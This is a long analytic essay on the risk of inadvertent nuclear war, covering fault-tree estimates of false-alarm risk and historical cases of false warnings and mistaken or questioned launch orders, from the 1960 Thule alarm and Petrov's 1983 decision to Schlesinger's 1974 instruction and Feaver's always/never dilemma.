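| Average time to resolve an alarm | Alarms that outlast 15.25 minutes | Alarms that outlast 3.25 minutes | Effect of losing three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.00002% | 4% | 20 times as many |
| 3.5 minutes | 1.3% | 40% | 2.4 times as many |
| 6 minutes | 8% | 58% | 1.6 times as many |

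The exponential shape is a guess. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it rests mainly on mathematical reasoning and that data should replace it when possible. NORAD's published counts do not include how long each conference lasted. If a telephone call settles most alarms within a minute but a few take hours to explain, the formula overstates the benefit of going from 15 minutes to 18, because those few would still be unexplained at 18 minutes.

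### From an unresolved alarm to a launch

An unresolved alarm leads to war only if other conditions also hold. Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, an engineering diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. The analyst adds the yearly rates of events when any one of them is enough, and multiplies the rate of a triggering event by the probability of each condition that must also hold.

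Their tree has separate branches for quiet times and crises. In quiet times, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it reaches a threat assessment conference, the officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and the leader decides to launch. In a crisis, an ordinary missile display conference can also lead to a launch if nobody has resolved it by the deadline. The tree includes nuclear terrorism that a government mistakes for an attack by the other country, but ordinary false alarms turned out to be at least ten times more important.

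The team ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia was 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that no leader would ever launch on a false alarm in quiet times, the median fell to 0.3 percent.

Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about what leaders would do. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false warning that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, and Russia did not launch. Their method starts by treating every probability of launch as equally likely, then adjusts for the record. One case without a launch lowers the average probability only to one in three. They found no applicable case for crises, so that average stayed at one in two. These numbers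 reflect a lack of evidence, and a reader who thinks presidents are much more cautious than that can lower the final estimate accordingly.

The historical record does little to test this result. The team calculated that 37 years without such a war would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only an average risk above 8 percent a year. At their mean estimate of 2 percent a year, the chance of 37 years without one is 47 percent, and the same record would also be unsurprising if the true risk were a hundred times lower.

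The comparison between policies may be more useful than the totals. Barrett and colleagues tested longer decision times by assuming that missile submarines stayed far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. If one country did this and the other believed it, the median fell from 0.9 to 0.5 percent. If both did, it fell to 0.3 percent. In the version where only crises are dangerous, it fell from 0.3 to 0.03 percent. The larger effect there makes sense because decision time enters the model through alarms that remain unresolved in a crisis, and extra minutes don't affect an alarm that officers have already promoted in quiet times.

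Extra minutes help in this model because the team assumed that a leader facing an unresolved alarm would not launch before the decision time ran out. If the process pushes presidents to launch at once, as Blair argued, keeping submarines distant would not help. The team also tested a measure that does not depend on the leader waiting. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time, without either side knowing when the other's were off alert, cut the median from 0.9 to 0.5 percent.

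### Why slow launches count against safety

In these models, a slow launch sequence is a disadvantage because it shortens the leader's decision time. Marsh allowed three extra minutes for the crews' shock and confusion. By the exponential formula, taking those minutes from the leader's decision time would leave 2.4 times as many false alarms unresolved at the deadline.

The calculation counts the decision time that friction takes up but none of its possible benefits. Marsh ended her timeline for accidental war at the last moment for a decision, and Barrett and colleagues treated the decision to launch as the launch itself. Neither allowed for a crew that doubts the order or a cancellation that arrives while the crew is still comparing codes. The models therefore cannot show whether friction below the president has ever protected anyone, only how much protection it would have to provide to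 justify the lost decision time.

Friction on the way up is harder to judge because a relay that takes some of the leader's time may also be where someone finds the error. Suppose automation speeds up the relay and raises decision time from 15.25 to 18.25 minutes. If officers still need an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, the share left unresolved falls by more than half. But if the faster relay also removes a useful check and the average rises by 41 seconds, the gain disappears. In the submarine case, three extra minutes are worth much more, and the average would have to rise by more than three minutes to cancel them. On this arithmetic, automation is easiest to justify where time is shortest, provided it does not make errors much harder to find.

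A complete comparison would also include the risk of failing to respond to a real attack. Marsh compared this error with a mistaken launch and argued that reducing the risk of one raises the risk of the other. None of the figures above measures the deterrence a country might lose by waiting.

### What the old data cannot show

The NORAD counts are more than 40 years old, and according to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Sensors, computers and procedures have changed since those counts, and had begun to change before Marsh finished her thesis. She noted that NORAD would probably no longer call a threat assessment conference if the sensor site could not confirm the warning, so the same computer fault might have added to the count in 1980 but not in 1985.

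The counts also do not include a crisis on the scale of 1962, although about half of the risk that Barrett and colleagues calculated comes from crises. False reports could become more common during a crisis. According to Hayes, operators in the regional warning system normally had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, but a site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis or war.

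The model's treatment of Russia is an even larger gap. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian procedures work roughly like American ones, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a different Soviet practice. After an alarm, the leaders could issue a preliminary command that made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which it expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A false alarm would produce no explosions, however long it remained unresolved. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, but Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same. If so, the 2013 model overstates the risk from the Russian side.

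The 2013 estimate still appears to be the latest public one based on recorded false-alarm rates. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) expanded the approach to 14 scenarios and collected 60 historical incidents, but it gives no probability because calculating one would have required too much guesswork. RAND, the research organization, describes three scenarios for an accidental launch and identifies the changing level of tension between the United States and Russia as an important factor in all of them.

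The military may have better data. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzed, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted, but the possibility of such reports "can never be eliminated". The instruction also refers to ten measures of the regional system's performance, but the government removed all ten from the released copy.

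## Case reports: false warnings caught on the way up

NORAD's conference counts show how often officers met to assess a warning, but not how they discovered that it was false. Enough evidence survives to work that out for seven alarms between 1960 and 1983. In each case, people below the national leader stopped the warning. Some waited until the predicted time of impact had passed, and some compared one sensor with another. Others had an explanation from outside the warning system or didn't believe what they saw.

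### Waiting for the impact

Shortly before 9:00 a.m. on October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a nuclear attack was under way, with impact expected near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which relies on Sagan's research for this case, reports that all of NORAD went on alert, but before anyone did more, word came that nothing had exploded at the expected time. The operators then traced the mistake to a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba, which they had been running when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them.

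Two checks that should have exposed the mistake were missing. Other radars covered the same area but were not operating, and the facility that normally told the operators when to expect a satellite had been given other work during the crisis. Bracken worried about this pattern, in which a high alert removes checks when a false warning is most believable. The only check left was to wait and see whether the attack arrived. That settled the matter quickly because the attack was expected within minutes, and such short notice also made it unlikely that anyone could have launched a reply before 9:02.

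Timing helped again on October 3, 1979. At 4:00 a.m., the Pentagon command center connected William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to a threat assessment conference. One of three West Coast radars, at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that it was "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

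According to Odom, the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have opened a higher conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered opening one but did not. No second radar had confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing.

The rules favored escalation. Under a White House table of notifications published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference was to become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD's assessment was "medium or high". NORAD's high confidence that morning may have referred to the equipment rather than the attack, but somebody in a hurry could easily have confused the two. A missing confirmation, a few minutes' delay and one officer's reluctance all contributed to the result, and it is hard to say which would have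 been enough alone.

The officers never needed to know what the radar had detected. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), Odom reported no sign of a malfunction. A falling Soviet space object was a possible cause, but further investigation made it look less probable, and the radar's software should have been able to tell such objects from missiles. A year later, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, attributed the alarm to a rocket body in a low, decaying orbit.

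On the evening of March 14, 1980, the Soviet Union launched real missiles from submarines near the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, as part of a training exercise. Odom wrote of two missile tracks, while Hart and Goldwater counted four missiles. One track's "fan", the area the missile might reach, extended to North America. Strategic Air Command (SAC) changed the readiness of its forces at 9:30 p.m. At 9:32 the Pentagon opened a threat assessment conference, and the president's emergency command aircraft began to roll. Five minutes later, officers placed the impacts in Kamchatka, on the Soviet side of the Pacific, and ended the conference.

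The officers needed a few minutes of tracking to learn where the missiles were going before they could dismiss the warning. Odom thought they might have avoided the conference but that it was prudent to call it. By his times, SAC took its first precautions two minutes before the start of the conference that was supposed to judge the threat, so the delay in assessment did not hold them back.

### Explanations from outside the warning system

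On October 5, 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported dozens of Soviet missiles heading for the United States, and NORAD went to its highest level of alert. The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway, and the computers classified them as a mass attack. Radars of this type gave about 15 minutes' warning, and the United States did not yet have infrared satellites to check a radar warning against.

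The contrary evidence was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits his presence with raising doubts that the attack was real. According to the National Security Archive, officers quickly understood that the report was false, while the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that the United States identified the Moon "later". Both may be right, since the staff could have dismissed the alarm before they could explain it, but neither account gives the time of each step. Personal doubt seems to have been the main reason they dismissed it, supported by the public knowledge of Khrushchev's visit. The political situation would not have helped at Moorestown two years later, because people already feared an attack from Cuba.

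On May 23, 1967, all three northern early-warning radar sites appeared to be jammed, though no missiles had shown up on the screens. Commanders who suspected the Soviet Union put additional forces in a "ready to launch" status, according to *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war*, an American Geophysical Union news release on research by the space physicist Delores Knipp and colleagues. Their paper, *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), traces the interference to a huge burst of radio noise from the Sun, at frequencies from 0.01 to 9 gigahertz. At almost the same time, X-rays from the Sun disrupted radio communication on the daylit side of the Earth.

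Three pieces of information suggested that the Sun was the cause. The Solar Forecast Center told NORAD about the storm, NORAD learned that all three sites were in sunlight, and the jamming faded as the solar emissions faded. The team assessing this information needed about ten minutes to decide that the cause was natural, National Geographic reports, and nobody called the president. In an attack, bomber crews would have had less than 15 minutes to take off. The forecasters' knowledge contributed most to identifying the cause, but it would have been useless if the commanders had acted in the first few minutes. By 1985, when Marsh described NORAD's procedures, reporting on solar activity was a regular task there.

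Launching the bombers would have been riskier than usual that day because a recall order might have had trouble reaching them. Knipp told EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* that constant contact with aircraft depended on the dayside radio links that the storm had disrupted.

### The simulated attack of November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack put its data onto NORAD's live warning display. SAC headquarters and the Pentagon's command center received the same picture. Staff could not immediately tell from the display that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's detailed account of the next few minutes, sent to President Carter, survives with Odom's memo to Brzezinski, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

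According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon took less than 60 seconds to notice anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. Officers at NORAD noticed inconsistencies in about a minute. The satellites were working normally and detected no launches. The radars were also working and detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Within six minutes of the first alarm, the threat assessment conference judged the attack false, and nobody opened a missile attack conference.

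The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data was on the operational system for three minutes and that NORAD formally assessed at eight minutes that no attack was under way. Documents posted by the National Security Archive in 2020 also give eight minutes for the assessment, and they report 1,400 missiles on the screens. The officers may have reached their own conclusion two minutes before NORAD formally stated its confidence that there was no attack.

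SAC and the Pentagon could compare the raw data with NORAD's version because, as Hart and Goldwater explain, the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their signals directly to all four main command posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on its results. Without a telephone call, the other posts would have found it harder to expose a simulated attack that involved only those sensors. Most of the protection on November 9 was therefore planned, and it needed very little time. Some of it was luck, since the Soviet Union did not invade Afghanistan until the next month. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that low tension between the two countries made people skeptical from the start.

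Accounts disagree about how far the forces reacted. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but Wright and the Union of Concerned Scientists write that missile crews went on higher alert and bombers or their crews got ready.

### Brzezinski's telephone call

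The best-known story about that alarm may be about a different night, or may never have happened as people tell it. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3:00 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles, called again to say there were 2,200, and called a third time with evidence against an attack. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he wanted to be sure SAC was launching its planes. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour.

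The details don't fit November 9 well. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of press coverage at the time, puts the alarm in the morning and reports that officials thought it too doubtful to notify top government leaders. The officials could have been hiding the call, as the National Security Archive suggested in 2012. But Brown's timetable leaves little time for three separate conversations, and he mentioned none of them in his account to Carter, as released. Brzezinski himself placed the call on November 19 in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*.

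The documents released in 2020 made June 3, 1980, seem a more likely date for Brzezinski's call. They include a note in which Odom described monitoring the Pentagon's conference call that night as "eerie". *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), by Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, originally dated Brzezinski's call to November 9, and Inter Press Service also published that version. Kimball's corrected version moves the call to 3:00 a.m. on June 3. That time fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m., but the corrected version still attributes the alarm to the test software behind the November one, when the cause in June was a faulty computer chip.

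Gates or Brzezinski may have combined events from several nights into one story. Odom did receive a call at 4:00 a.m. in October 1979, but he left Brzezinski out of the conference and wrote to him afterwards. The story is therefore weak evidence of how a senior official behaves when a warning arrives, although it has been the main American example of an official who chose to wait.

### Petrov's doubt

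On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signaled that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. U.S.-Soviet relations were very bad, and earlier that month the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the warning center and had only minutes to decide. The satellite appeared to be working properly, so procedure required him to report an attack. Instead, he told his commanders that the alarm was false, without knowing whether he was right, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from cloud tops had set off the warning.

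Petrov later explained that people don't start a war with only five missiles. He had no new evidence, but the warning didn't match what he expected a real attack to look like. The same reasoning would have failed on November 9, 1979, when the simulation contained the kind of mass attack that American officers had trained for. Officers who judge warnings this way catch the odd ones but may accept a false one that resembles the attack they expect.

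Accounts of what he did differ slightly. In Kimball's version, he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says he reported it to his commanders as false. The second version matters for the relay chain because his superiors would then have known about the alarm and could have overruled him.

### If the leader had heard at once

The last column of the table is a judgment about whether the national leader in each case would have found the error in time if they had joined the line at the first alarm and seen only the data the duty officers had.

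| Alarm | Known times | Contrary evidence | What mainly stopped it | Caught if the leader had heard at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 5, 1960 | About 15 minutes' warning | Khrushchev was in New York | Personal doubt | Probably, since the leader knew this too |
| Moorestown, October 28, 1962 | Reported just before 9:00, impact due 9:02 | No explosion | Delay | Yes, at 9:02, with almost no time to act earlier |
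| Solar storm, May 23, 1967 | About 10 minutes to resolve | Solar forecast, radar sites in sunlight | Expert check, with delay | Probably, if the leader waited for the forecasters |
| Mount Hebo, October 3, 1979 | 4:00 a.m., 4 to 5 minutes left | No second radar track, impact time passing | Check, delay and doubt together | Only if the leader waited |
| Simulated attack, November 9, 1979 | Anomalies in 1 minute, judged false in under 6 | Satellites and radars saw nothing | Required check | Yes, with direct sensor data; doubtful from NORAD's display alone |
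| Kurile launches, March 14, 1980 | Conference 9:32 p.m., ended 5 minutes later | Impacts in Kamchatka | Delay | Only if the leader waited |
| Petrov, September 26, 1983 | A few minutes | Only five missiles | Personal doubt | Uncertain |

The Soviet case is uncertain because it depends on what Petrov's superiors would have done. If Podvig is right that the General Staff expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching, an alarm that reached the top would still have ended without a launch, perhaps after a preliminary command. Petrov's decision would then have prevented mainly a dangerous alert rather than a war. The Union of Concerned Scientists is more pessimistic and counts his judgment as one of very few safeguards in the chain.

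In most of these cases, somebody received the warning immediately and then spent one to ten minutes learning more. None of the errors came to light because a message was slow to travel. A leader on the line could have used those minutes in the same way. But even if a delay lasts no longer and reveals the same facts, it is safer with a duty officer, who cannot order a launch, than with a president, who can and who has advisers on the line counting down the time.

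In October 1979, Odom told Brzezinski that the White House switchboard could have put him and the president on the line "instantly", but that the data would have been too uncertain for them to make a confident decision. The equipment for an almost immediate warning already existed, but the officers who ran the conferences kept the president out of them by judgment and procedure. This part of the friction was therefore more deliberate than it looks from outside.

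The Soviet leadership thought this filtering was dangerous. After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message, which Secretary of State Vance (1979) forwarded. Brezhnev had read that nobody told Carter or Brown about the alarm at the time, and he complained that the world could come to the edge of a precipice without American leaders knowing. His objection has some force, because if the officers had been wrong to dismiss the warning, the president would have lost the minutes they spent on it.

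### What the record leaves out

These seven cases cannot show how often delay catches a false warning, because the way cases get recorded is bound to make delay look important. If delay had failed and a war had followed, historians would have had little chance to record the case. And an officer who dismisses a false signal in ten seconds has no reason to write a memo about it, so the better-documented alarms tend to be those that lasted several minutes and reached senior people.

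Even the official totals depend on how "false alarm" is defined. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (March 1978), Brzezinski told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. Yet NORAD held 43 conferences on possible threats in 1977 alone, so officials must have reserved "false alarm" for something more serious. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such errors might happen two or three times a year.

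Secrecy keeps more cases out of the record, or delays their disclosure for decades. Knipp first told the story of the 1967 storm publicly in 2016, and no detailed accounts exist of what each bomber base did. A minor false alert on May 28, 1980, became public only in 2012. Far fewer Soviet incidents are known, although there were presumably many. Officials also had reasons to discourage outside scrutiny. In a 1980 White House memo, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the writer opposed an outside study of the false alarms because it could lead to "debates we cannot win" about weaknesses in the command system.

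Some of the evidence also depends on memory. Petrov's reasoning comes from what he said years later, and accounts give at least three different dates for Brzezinski's telephone call. The memos Odom wrote within hours of the October and March alarms are better evidence. So is Brown's timetable, though Brown was also defending a system he was responsible for.

### Brown's "human safeguards" and Sagan's reply

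Brown told Carter that the November alarm showed that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way", and he praised a design that let human judgment override computer mistakes. In his covering note to the president, Brzezinski summarized this as a vindication of the system.

After the June 1980 alarms, Brown (1980) accepted in *False Missile Alerts* that short missile flight times made a partly automated warning system necessary and that its automated parts would sometimes mislead. The Defense Department had therefore made "human safeguards" an integral part of the system, and he was confident that they would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They concluded that the whole system had worked properly because people had correctly judged the bad data from the machines.

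Brown's argument is stronger than his critics sometimes allow. In November 1979, officers noticed the problem within a minute, using means the designers had provided and without disobeying anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) that the world has been lucky and that individuals have often saved it by breaking protocol. Petrov fits that description, and perhaps the duty officer in the Mount Hebo case does too, but the NORAD staff don't. Still, Brown had only a handful of cases, far too few to support his claim that people would catch all false alerts.

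Sagan replied that the alarms came from deeper faults in the command system's design, and that defense officials had convinced themselves the system was "foolproof". The history of the test software supports him. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had ruled out a repeat. In March 1980, NORAD's commander reported "stringent safeguards" against one. Both men were referring to the November fault, and within three months a different fault had caused new alarms. Marshal Shulman (1979), a State Department adviser, had already complained of "complacency" in the handling of false alerts, which he said were not rare.

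Sagan warned that a false alarm could coincide with a Soviet missile test. This was plausible, since the Kurile launches came only four months after the simulated attack. If the two had happened together, the officers who checked their sensors on November 9 would have found real missiles in the air, and the comparison that took them a minute might have taken five or more.

The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests judging near misses by how many safeguards remained, as well as by how they ended. Most past incidents involved one or two failures, and the danger grows as fewer safeguards remain. By that measure, some of the seven alarms were much more dangerous than others. In November 1979 the satellites, the radars and the direct links to the command posts were all working, and any of them could have exposed the error. At Moorestown the backup radars were off and nobody had warned the operators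 about the satellite, so NORAD learned the alarm was false only at 9:02, when Tampa had not been hit.

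## Case reports: orders questioned or stopped on the way down

All seven false warnings ended before a national leader had to decide anything, so they did not test the other half of the relay chain, from the leader to the weapon. In that half, the forces may receive an order that nobody meant to send, or the leader may give an order that is reckless, illegal or based on a false warning. Authentication can catch some unintended orders, but it cannot catch a bad order that the president actually gave.

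### The sabotage alarm of October 1962

Around midnight on October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence. Investigators later decided it was a large animal, probably a bear. By then the alarm had spread through the regional air defense network, and at least one squadron had taken it as a signal to launch its nuclear-armed fighters.

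*The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, the official account by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, reports that the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the klaxon and, as a precaution, sent its alert F-106s towards take-off. Someone cleared up the confusion and recalled them before any left the ground. The incident led to changes in the klaxon system at Duluth.

Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) repeats a fuller version of the story from an interview with Sagan. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead of the sabotage alarm. The pilots started their engines, believing war had begun. A commander called Duluth for confirmation, learned that the alarm was false, and drove onto the runway with lights flashing, shouting at them not to launch.

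Both accounts may describe the same event, because some of the Duluth squadron's aircraft had moved to Volk Field on October 23. But the official history places the klaxon at Duluth and mentions neither bad wiring nor a car. It is well established that armed interceptors started towards take-off on a mistaken signal, but there is weaker evidence that a car drove onto the runway. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* traces Sagan's version to declassified documents and interviews with pilots, and describes the details as still unclear. Later retellings add little evidence because many of them depend on Sagan. For example, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of mishaps follows his book wherever sources disagree.

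In both versions, the useful delay was the time it took to get a fighter off the ground. In an August test, the Duluth squadron had needed 19 minutes just to get all its pilots into their seats, although alert aircraft were supposed to be airborne within 15. The crews were probably quicker in October, after several days of crisis. No pilot in either version stopped the launch by doubting the signal, and in the official one the squadron went ahead to be safe because it didn't recognize the klaxon.

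If Sagan's version is right, the false signal came over the alarm circuit and the correction came by telephone, while the aircraft were still on the ground. Communications at Volk Field were limited. McMullen and colleagues report that most of the dispersal bases had only single, non-tactical lines to their headquarters. Volk Field was fully operational only in summer, and the air division had been rushing to find enough control tower operators, which may explain why a commander would need a car to stop the aircraft.

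The titles of some retellings overstate the stakes. The F-106s carried the MB-1, an unguided rocket for destroying bombers in flight. In *Nuclear Armament*, an official history of these weapons, Ray gives the rocket's range as about six miles and explains that its warhead could arm only after a proper launch and some distance of flight. A take-off would not have been an attack on the Soviet Union, and Sagan told Racket that there would have been "many steps to all-out nuclear war".

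Sagan worried more about what a lone pilot might do with the rocket. Strategic bombers needed a second order to fly past a "Fail Safe" point, and Time magazine, in *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, expected commanders to recognize a false alarm long before the crews reached that point. In an interceptor, Sagan said, only the pilot's determination and training kept the weapon from being used. His book raised the possibility that such a pilot would shoot down an American bomber. This was plausible because Strategic Air Command had dispersed its bombers on October 23, to the complete surprise of the air division responsible for Duluth and Volk Field.

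In November, the Air Defense Command introduced a new procedure for reporting sabotage. A sentry's first report still went up through the command posts immediately, but a second, more serious report followed only if a preliminary investigation did not rule out sabotage. An airman soon triggered the procedure by taking a shortcut to work through a restricted area, and according to the official account, the procedure worked very efficiently.

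### The emergency message of February 20, 1971

On a Saturday morning in 1971, a teletype operator at the national warning center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, was due to send a weekly test to the country's radio and television stations. At 9:33 Eastern time, the operator fed in the wrong tape. The message announced a national emergency in the president's name and told stations to stop normal broadcasting at once. It carried the code word "hatefulness", which matched the authentication word stations held for that day.

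Some stations obeyed, including WOWO in Fort Wayne, Indiana, where an announcer interrupted a pop song to read the alert, and a recording survives. Many others carried on with their programs. Some staff missed the message or didn't know the procedure, and others assumed that any message arriving at the usual test time was the test. By one often repeated estimate, only about a fifth of the stations that received the message followed the instructions in full. The center tried several times to cancel the alert without the right code word, and sent a valid cancellation only after 40 minutes.

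No weapons were involved, but the stations were in much the same position as a missile crew. The center sent them a short, preformatted order that passed the code check but contained no evidence of whether the emergency was real. The check could not catch this error because the operator had sent a real emergency tape with a real code. A launch order sent by mistake with valid codes would also pass.

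The cancellation is more worrying. If an order needs a code to be accepted, a cancellation must need one too, or an enemy could cancel a real order with a forged message. People who discover a terrible mistake then have to find the right code in a hurry. In 1971 this took 40 minutes, while land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive an order.

The stations' disbelief is weaker evidence about how launch crews would behave. Missile crews train constantly and have little outside information, whereas broadcasters had telephones, news wires and other stations to consult, and few had rehearsed for nuclear war. Stations that ignored this alert because it came at the usual time for a test would have ignored a real one too, so their disbelief doesn't show good judgment. The event certainly happened, because the text of the message and the WOWO recording survive,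 and newspapers reported the mistake the next day.

### Schlesinger's instruction

In both cases, nobody with authority had meant to give the order. A nuclear order that a president meant to give would be a much harder test, and the evidence about such orders is poorer.

In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. Newspapers published the story within weeks of Nixon's resignation, and Schlesinger later confirmed its outline. Accounts differ on whether Secretary of State Henry Kissinger could also approve an order, and on whether Schlesinger feared a nuclear launch or an attempt to use troops to keep Nixon in office. The evidence that he gave some such instruction is fairly strong, but no written version is publicly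 known and its exact terms are uncertain.

Nixon never gave an order that tested Schlesinger's instruction, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. It could have stopped an order only if the duty officers in the Pentagon's command center had heard about the instruction and were willing to keep a president waiting while they looked for Schlesinger. He had no legal power to veto the order.

This delay was deliberate, unlike those at Volk Field, although no rule provided for it. An hour spent finding Schlesinger would have done no harm if Nixon had ordered a strike unprompted, but in a real submarine attack, by Marsh's later estimates, a single telephone call might have used up all the available time.

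### The order that Nixon may have given in 1969

On April 15, 1969, North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft over the Sea of Japan and killed all 31 people aboard. According to a story in Anthony Summers's biography of Nixon, *The Arrogance of Power* (2000), the president was drunk that night and ordered a tactical nuclear strike. In this account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff began to consider targets, but Kissinger telephoned them and they agreed to do nothing until Nixon was sober in the morning.

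The story comes from George Carver, a senior CIA official who died six years before the book appeared. Carver is not known to have been part of the telephone call, and no record of the order has been found. Bruce Charles, an American pilot stationed in South Korea at the time, told NPR in 2010 that he had been put on alert to drop a nuclear bomb on a North Korean airfield, and that his commander later told him to stand down. His account makes it more plausible that the military prepared for a nuclear strike. But commanders can raise an alert without an order to attack, and Charles could not have known what Nixon had said. Declassified documents from later in 1969 describe nuclear options against North Korea, but these were plans, not orders.

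The evidence for the order is therefore weak, and the evidence that Kissinger delayed it is weaker still. If the story is true, the delay lasted a whole night, far longer than any in the warning cases, and was possible because no attack was on its way. Writers often cite two other incidents as proof that one person's refusal prevented a launch, but both are also disputed. For the Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962, Baum and colleagues found one account in which the second captain blocked the use of a nuclear torpedo and another in which the crew never came close to firing it. The claim that an order was given the same month to launch nuclear cruise missiles from Okinawa rests mainly on the memory of one former airman, and other veterans reject it.

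### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering was an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam. In late 1973, while training to be a missile launch officer, he asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he left the service in 1975.

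Hering's own account and press reports from the time document this case well, but it concerns a question asked in a classroom, not an order. Hering maintained that he would have obeyed a lawful order and wanted to know what check existed on an unlawful one. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know this. That was reasonable from its point of view, because a crew underground cannot examine the president, and the land-based missiles could not launch in time if every crew had to satisfy itself about the president's state of mind before turning its keys.

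His removal suggests that the Air Force was reducing human hesitation through its choice of people as well as its equipment. If it lost trainees who asked such questions, the remaining crews would be less likely to hesitate than a random group of officers. It is impossible to tell from one man's career how much difference this made. Even a doubtful officer who stayed would have had little effect, because two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its missiles.

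### The always/never dilemma

A military that hesitates has problems of its own, though these stories usually appear as examples of good sense. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Measures that help ensure weapons always launch when properly ordered tend to make it harder to ensure they never launch by mistake, and vice versa. For example, a crew that stops to question its orders makes a mistaken launch less likely but also makes a proper one less certain.

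One objection to hesitation is that it weakens civilian control. Schlesinger, unlike the president, was not elected. If a defense secretary can hold up an order because it seems unusual, other officials can do the same to orders they merely dislike. An officer who is free to judge a president's reasons may also decide that the president is too timid, rather than too reckless. Most people who admire Schlesinger's instruction would probably be alarmed by a general who gave a similar one.

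The other objection is that an enemy who expected American officers to refuse might think it could attack without retaliation, which would weaken deterrence. This seems less persuasive. A few doubtful crews would make little difference to the number of missiles launched, and an enemy would have to be very confident of widespread refusal to risk its cities. Widespread hesitation at the top of the chain would matter more, because far fewer people work there and each of them handles every order.

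Defenders of hesitation reply that the law already requires some of it. American military personnel must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly illegal ones, and the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons too. Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that he would have questioned an order he thought unlawful and would not have been ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official at the same hearing, pointed out that a president could replace a commander who refused. Replacing the commander would at least take time, and if no attack were incoming, the delay might be long enough for others to step in.

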